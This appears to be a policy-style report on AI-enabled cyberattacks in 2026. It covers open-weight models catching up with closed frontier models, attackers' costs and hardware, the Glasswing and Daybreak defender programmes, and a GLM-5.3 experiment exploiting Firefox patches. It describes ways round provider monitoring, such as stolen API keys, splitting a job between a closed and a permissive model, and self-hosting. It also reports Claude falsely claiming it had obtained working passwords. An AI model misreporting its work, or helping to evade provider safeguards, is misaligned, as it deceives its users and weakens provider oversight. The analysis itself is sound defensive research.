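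The espionage campaign was an extreme case of a fairly common kind of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail to analyse. Two-thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but the share of account holders that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of that rise.

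Attackers kept using Claude after capable open models became available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes Russian spies who targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and extortionists linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. In another case, a team that included two Chinese students had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock. One of the team's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

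Several of these attackers stole their access. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) and got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. Stolen keys let attackers work at someone else's expense and hide among the owner's requests. They also give people whom a provider has banned an alternative to giving up or moving to an open model. But unlike requests to a downloaded model, requests made with a stolen key go through the provider's servers, where the provider may notice the attack.

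A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Given that effort, the attacker evidently didn't think the available open models were good enough.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have its strictest safeguards. But Fable 5 had been public for only about two months by the end of August, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. If the safeguards prevented such activity, attackers who want models this capable will have more reason to switch once an open model is equally capable. Until then, many can manage with older Claude models.

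Attackers can also combine models. BigGo ファイナンス reports that Chinese hackers use ChatGPT and Claude Code where useful, alongside DeepSeek. Attackers could give a closed model the parts of a job that look innocent and use a permissive one for the rest. Controls on the closed model would then make attacks less convenient without stopping them.

### Why private use leaves so little evidence

A victim's records show the commands that reached its network, but usually not which model chose them. The way investigators learned of each operation therefore depended heavily on where the model ran:

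| Operation | Model and access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked groups, reported August 2026 (Bloomberg) | Often DeepSeek, access unclear | TeamT5's research on the groups |
| Lone attacker in Zhuhai, May 2026 (Unit 42) | DeepSeek, through its own service | The agent exposed the attacker's files |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 (CyberScoop) | Unknown | Dream found an archive online |
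| Espionage group, September 2025 (Anthropic) | Claude, through Anthropic's service | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Hacktivist, spring 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude, with stolen keys | Anthropic's investigation |

Anthropic can search its records for suspicious behaviour and publish what it finds. DeepSeek presumably has similar records of people who use its service, but according to Lee's essay, the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products. If attackers run a model themselves, they hold the only records. Outsiders then have to wait for a mistake like the one in Zhuhai, or for someone to obtain the attacker's files, as OALABS did with those of the young man who broke into 14 companies.

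None of the operations in the table clearly involved downloaded weights, but such use could still be common, because a competent attacker with a private server would rarely leave any sign of the model. The gap between Anthropic's 832 banned accounts and the few known cases of open-model misuse reflects differences in monitoring more than attackers' preferences. Plenty of attackers still used Claude in the summer of 2026, so the switch to open models is far from complete.

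### What an attack costs to run

Open models are so cheap to run that cost will rarely stop an attack. AISI's 100-million-token runs cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both always solved. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

An attacker could therefore buy about 70 long runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. That helps if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, then on average

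*cost per success = c / p*

Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's new ranges cost about $42 each. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost the same, each successful break-in would cost about $140 at a success rate of three in ten, and about $420 at one in ten, the model's rate on the harder range.

Either sum is tiny compared with what criminals hope to earn. The man who tried to reach the unreleased Claude model had earlier sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. Low costs probably matter more for potential victims who would otherwise be too small to be worth attacking. Anthropic expects AI to make them worthwhile targets, because it reduces the labour an attack takes while the likely payoff stays about the same.

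An attacker who wants privacy can't rely on the prices that developers of open models advertise. A hosting company spreads the cost of its machines over many customers, but an attacker with a private server pays for it even when it is idle.

### Hardware and outside hosts

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 12 chips, and running the model takes additional memory. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so an attacker would need two servers working together. V4-Pro's weights take up 865 gigabytes and would fit on one server. Both models already use only about four and a half bits per weight, so compressing them further without losing quality would be difficult.

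Almost nobody has this equipment at home, but people can rent it by the hour. The rental company can check who its customer is and respond to complaints, though it normally doesn't see what the customer asks a model to do. Having to rent is a fairly minor obstacle for an organised group, though a real one for a teenager. Anthropic found that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate was already running ten rented Amazon servers to search mobile apps for passwords, although ordinary servers are much cheaper than ones full of AI chips.

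Sending requests to a company that already runs the model is far easier than running it on a private server. The Zhuhai attacker did this even though DeepSeek publishes its weights, so hosts may have more opportunity to stop attackers than the argument about downloaded models suggests. If DeepSeek and other hosts monitored customers as closely as Anthropic does, they would probably catch some people who lack the skill or patience to run their own server. But a single host with lax monitoring would let those people avoid detection, unless they had trouble finding it.

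Smaller models avoid the hardware problem, but an attacker who runs everything at home still gives up a good deal of capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a home computer should now be able to run a model about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models used in the 14 break-ins that OALABS investigated. But Epoch measured general ability, which may not carry over to long attacks. In Mozilla's September 2026 figures, the best model for a single graphics chip also scored 13 points lower on the Intelligence Index than the best model for a single server.

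### How much the harness matters

A good harness can make up for part of a model's weakness. Security engineer Niels Provos used his own harness to reproduce vulnerability discoveries announced for frontier models. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that he also found new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, a predecessor of GLM-5.2. Provos concludes that the ability to find vulnerabilities comes from the harness as well as from the most advanced models.

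His new discoveries are stronger evidence than his rediscoveries, because a flaw is easier to find when you know it exists. Open models were also already closest to closed ones at finding flaws. His results don't show that a harness would help as much with writing exploits, although GLM-5.3's exploit score in the Japanese tests also depended heavily on the harness.

Closed models benefit from a better harness too. In a test by the security company Graphistry, using its own harness, Claude Opus solved 35 of 59 hacking challenges and GLM-5.2 solved 28, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. With so few challenges, a difference of seven could be due to chance. If harnesses help both kinds of model equally, open models stay just as far behind, but an attacker using one can still break into systems that were previously out of reach.

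Guru and colleagues found that harnesses also distinguished the most dangerous users of Claude. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk scores (*r* = 0.28).

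It isn't clear how much skill it takes to get such a harness working. Anthropic warns that anyone can now download attack software with much of the same design. Dream studied the Taiwan operation and wrote that a system at that level "takes more work than ‘just’ running a model" (CyberScoop). The two cases built on public harnesses are consistent with Dream's view. The Taiwan attackers adjusted theirs carefully and succeeded, while the Zhuhai agent failed. But the targets also differed, and Unit 42 thinks the Zhuhai agent would have got into systems with weaker default settings.

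Models also make mistakes that slow attackers down. Claude sometimes reported obtaining working passwords for the espionage group when it hadn't, so people had to check its results. Open models would probably need at least as much checking on a long operation, because they have had trouble recovering from setbacks in Irregular's tests.

The best-funded groups may not need open models. Lee describes a contractor for China's security ministry and army that ran a large automated scanning platform from 2018 until June 2026. Its engineers had built the platform years before AI agents could do the job. For such groups, an open model mainly saves labour. It makes more difference to a small team that could not have hired such engineers, especially if someone has already published a working harness.

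## Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

The first defenders to use Claude Mythos Preview had roughly four to seven months before an open-weight model caught up with it, depending on which model counts as having caught up. In the first weeks, they found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Where figures exist, they fixed flaws much more slowly than they found them. GLM-5.3 can turn some published fixes into working attacks within two days, so installing fixes slowly is more dangerous than it used to be.

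### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own systems and open-source software for weaknesses. Anthropic expected the partners to share what they learned where they could. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

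In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, or how many users had installed the fixes.

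It gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and about 1% of the possible serious flaws the model had flagged. The 530 include some that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them.

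In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched, calls the data "fishy" and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The open-source figures support the first complaint. Anthropic had already responded to that point, saying that it was still early in the 90 days it gives maintainers, that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers are overloaded, with some asking it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that nobody has fixed, but that reason had weakened by late August, when the 90 days ran out for everything reported by 22 May. A newer count of fixes would therefore be the best test of Schneier's suspicion.

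Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. The comparison suggests that the shortage was more of people to check and repair code than of models that could find the flaws.

Epoch AI reached a similar view in June. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Epoch could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a sudden rise in spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that earlier AI tools had missed in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. If older models could have found most of the flaws, exclusive access mattered less for finding them. It may still have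 saved a lot of work, because Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has given more people access. In April it was already expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider set of security products, which originally had three levels of access. CyberScoop describes these as ordinary GPT-5.5, a version for vetted people doing defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under controlled conditions.

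OpenAI has since added two tiers for approved defenders. Most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which covers tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards (Morris, *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*). Daybreak Red provides specialised models for riskier research, including one that accepts requests to develop exploits that ordinary models often refuse.

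Individuals, companies and governments can all apply for Blue, but a company's own administrator must submit its application (OpenAI). Users may do only authorised defensive work and remain subject to OpenAI's usage policies and other safeguards. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and wanted defenders to use it within six months (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*).

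Anthropic and OpenAI have both widened access a good deal, but much of this came late. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when Glasswing had room for about 200 organisations. Anthropic opened a larger, three-tier programme on 6 October, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due. OpenAI's $1 billion also came after GLM-5.3. This lends some support to Saxe's complaint that restriction keeps good tools from most defenders, although anyone who installs updates from Apple or Microsoft benefits from Glasswing without using the model.

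### How long the head start lasted

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Glasswing began and did nearly as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's first comparison of the two on a long attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that Anthropic had expected another company to need six to 18 months, and concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

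That conclusion was premature. OpenAI kept strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, so the release ended Anthropic's lead over a rival without giving attackers an uncontrolled model. The two models were also less evenly matched than early comparisons suggested. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Glasswing partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

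The head start over attackers ended when people could download a comparable model, and there are at least three candidates:

| What counts as catching up | Weights public | Time since 7 April | Time since 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 completes AISI's older range once in ten attempts | 27 July | 111 days | 55 days |
| GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits | About 28 August | 143 days | 87 days |
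| Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the newer Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges | 4 November | 211 days | 155 days |

The last column shows the most time that the 150 organisations admitted in June could have had with the model. A water company in that group may have had less than three months with the model before GLM-5.3 arrived.

GLM-5.3 is probably the right model to judge Glasswing by, because the programme was meant to remove flaws before attackers could exploit them, and GLM-5.3 was the first open model to write exploits about that well. By that measure, the original partners had nearly five months, plus the weeks some of them had before the announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro better indicates when attackers could download a model able to carry out a whole attack on a network with basic protections.

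The partners with Mythos 5 had 148 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, but the American export order kept them from using Mythos 5 for 19 of those days.

Anthropic underestimated open developers as well. On 2 June it predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class in six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. GLM-5.3's weights were due 87 days later. The forecast wasn't strictly wrong, because it was about many companies and GLM-5.3 came from only one, but anyone who had planned on six months would have been unprepared.

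### Getting a fix to the people who need it

By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it. If the maintainers produce a patch sooner, the researchers wait about 45 days after the patch so that users have time to install it. These intervals allow a rough check on whether five months was enough. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that speed, patching and installation would take about 59 days. If a patch took the full 90 days and users then had 45 more to install it, the total would be about 135 days.

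| Time to produce the patch | Latest report date to finish before GLM-5.3 | Latest report date to finish before Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 30 June | 6 September |
| 90 days | 15 April | 22 June |

On 22 May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report to open-source maintainers. At the faster speed, there was time to deal with them before GLM-5.3, but at the slower speed, the time had run out five weeks earlier.

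The faster speed is optimistic. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had finished patching, and they had not yet patched six out of seven. The 45 days are likewise an allowance for users, and Anthropic says the time from discovering a flaw to widely installing its patch is often "long" but does not measure it. If organisations take months to install patches, as the slowest surely do, a five-month head start gives them very little protection.

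Defenders also have more updates to install. In the spring, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a coming "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). The surge was visible by autumn, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that some large suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, had patched over a thousand in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

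### What GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's fixes

Attackers can often read an open-source project's fixes before users receive them. This delay, called the patch gap, used to matter less because few people had the expertise to turn a fix into an exploit.

Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could now do that work on Firefox, which has about 200 million users. They chose six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public at its release. They meant the set-up to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, and they told the model the task was a security exercise.

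GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six. If a user had only opened the attacker's web page, the attack would have copied a file from their computer, and the same access could have exposed saved passwords. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider refused or blocked the work.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment, so the first working attack cost much more than the later ones. This would deter a lone amateur more than an organised group, which could spread the cost over many victims or sell the result.

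The experiment has other limits. The team spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. The researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better open models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only days after they published. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder.

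Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If Mozilla published a fix just after one release and shipped it in the next, an attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would still have about five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and getting them to users faster. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally discuss and review changes in public.

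Keeping source code secret helps less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a test on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into attacks that took full control of the machine. Nobody has published the same test with an open-weight model, but since open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, it would be unwise to assume that they can't do the same.

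These results weaken the argument for a head start at one step, the time between a fix's release and its installation. Finding a flaw early gives no lasting protection until users install the fix, and releasing the fix alerts attackers to the flaw. When only Mythos Preview and a few experts could exploit that information quickly, users who were slow to update ran a modest risk. Now anyone can download a model that can do so, and each of the thousands of fixes that Glasswing and Daybreak produce can endanger people who haven't installed it yet.

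Glasswing was still worth doing, because attackers with a good open model could eventually have found many of the flaws unaided. Users who installed the fixes before late August are also protected. But the benefit goes mostly to people whose devices update automatically. An organisation that takes two months to test an update may be easier to attack after the fix is released than before, because attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves.

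### Grounds for calm

AISI's simulated networks still had no security staff defending them when two OpenAI models completed the hardest network, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished. AISI had not planted any flaw for the models to find, but a configuration mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI intended.

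The NCSC cautioned that this did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and thought such attacks would probably be detectable (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). It also called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards.

Detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took five hours and 18 minutes, so an attack at that speed could start after staff leave for the day and finish before they return. Hugging Face had good monitoring, but the intruding models still spread through its systems over a weekend. Many smaller organisations have nobody monitoring their systems at night.

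**No wave of attacks is visible so far.** When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, after GLM-5.3's release, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more vulnerabilities to match the surge in discoveries. That agrees with Lambert's impression that little had changed in the first month. The period after GLM-5.3 is a more relevant test than GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI noted in June that some people doubted the danger because that launch had not led to a catastrophe, but this was weak evidence because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

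The NCSC's assessment is real evidence, and more than two months is long enough for a determined criminal to have tried the model. But the NCSC made it a day before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so it doesn't cover the stronger model. Investigators also often learn of an intrusion long after it happened. Horne himself expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, mainly because attackers can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated.

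In early December, The Record reported that the American Bar Association blamed "AI-powered malicious activity" for keeping its website down for ten days. This doesn't settle whether defenders have enough time, because it was a single outage and disrupting a website can take far less skill than breaking into a network.

**Defenders can use the same models.** This is the most solid of the three. Paul Chichester of the NCSC told security teams that "attackers aren’t omnipotent" and urged them to use AI to their advantage (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). Programmers can use the models to check their code before release, which removes flaws without publishing a fix for attackers to study. Some of Glasswing's partners now do this with Mythos Preview. Others have used it outside software, including a bank that stopped a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer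 with its help.

Even with equal models, though, defenders are at a disadvantage, because they have to find and fix every serious opening while an attacker needs only one. Chichester himself added that "we can’t patch everything", because every organisation has systems it can't update. Defenders can also lose access to closed models. On 8 December, Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, which presumably includes people who test encryption to improve it. Defenders could still fall back on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

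### The NCSC's forecast and its advice

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Based on AISI's estimates of the lag, it expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, published a week later, support the forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, so an open model would match it between March and June 2027 if the lag stays at four to seven months.

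GPT-6.2 Astra's median success on Zero Energy cost $168, and an open model that matched it would probably cost less.

The NCSC considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Its advice has three priorities, in this order:

1. Disconnect from the internet whatever doesn't need to be there. Put many of the remaining systems behind an identity check or a private company network, monitor them continuously, and patch them "within hours (rather than days)".
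2. Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside.
3. Strengthen everything else with passkeys or a second login step, tested backups and practice in responding to an attack.

The order makes sense given the Firefox experiment. Patching within hours shortens the time an attacker has after an update ships, but doesn't help in the days before, when the fix is public but users can't install it yet. A system off the internet is much harder to reach during both periods, whichever flaw the attacker has found. Backups limit the damage even from attacks that nobody could have patched against.

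These measures also take time. A hospital can't start patching within hours just because an agency recommends it, and replacing an old system may take longer than the three to six months left before those dates. The hospital can probably disconnect some systems this month, without access to any AI model.
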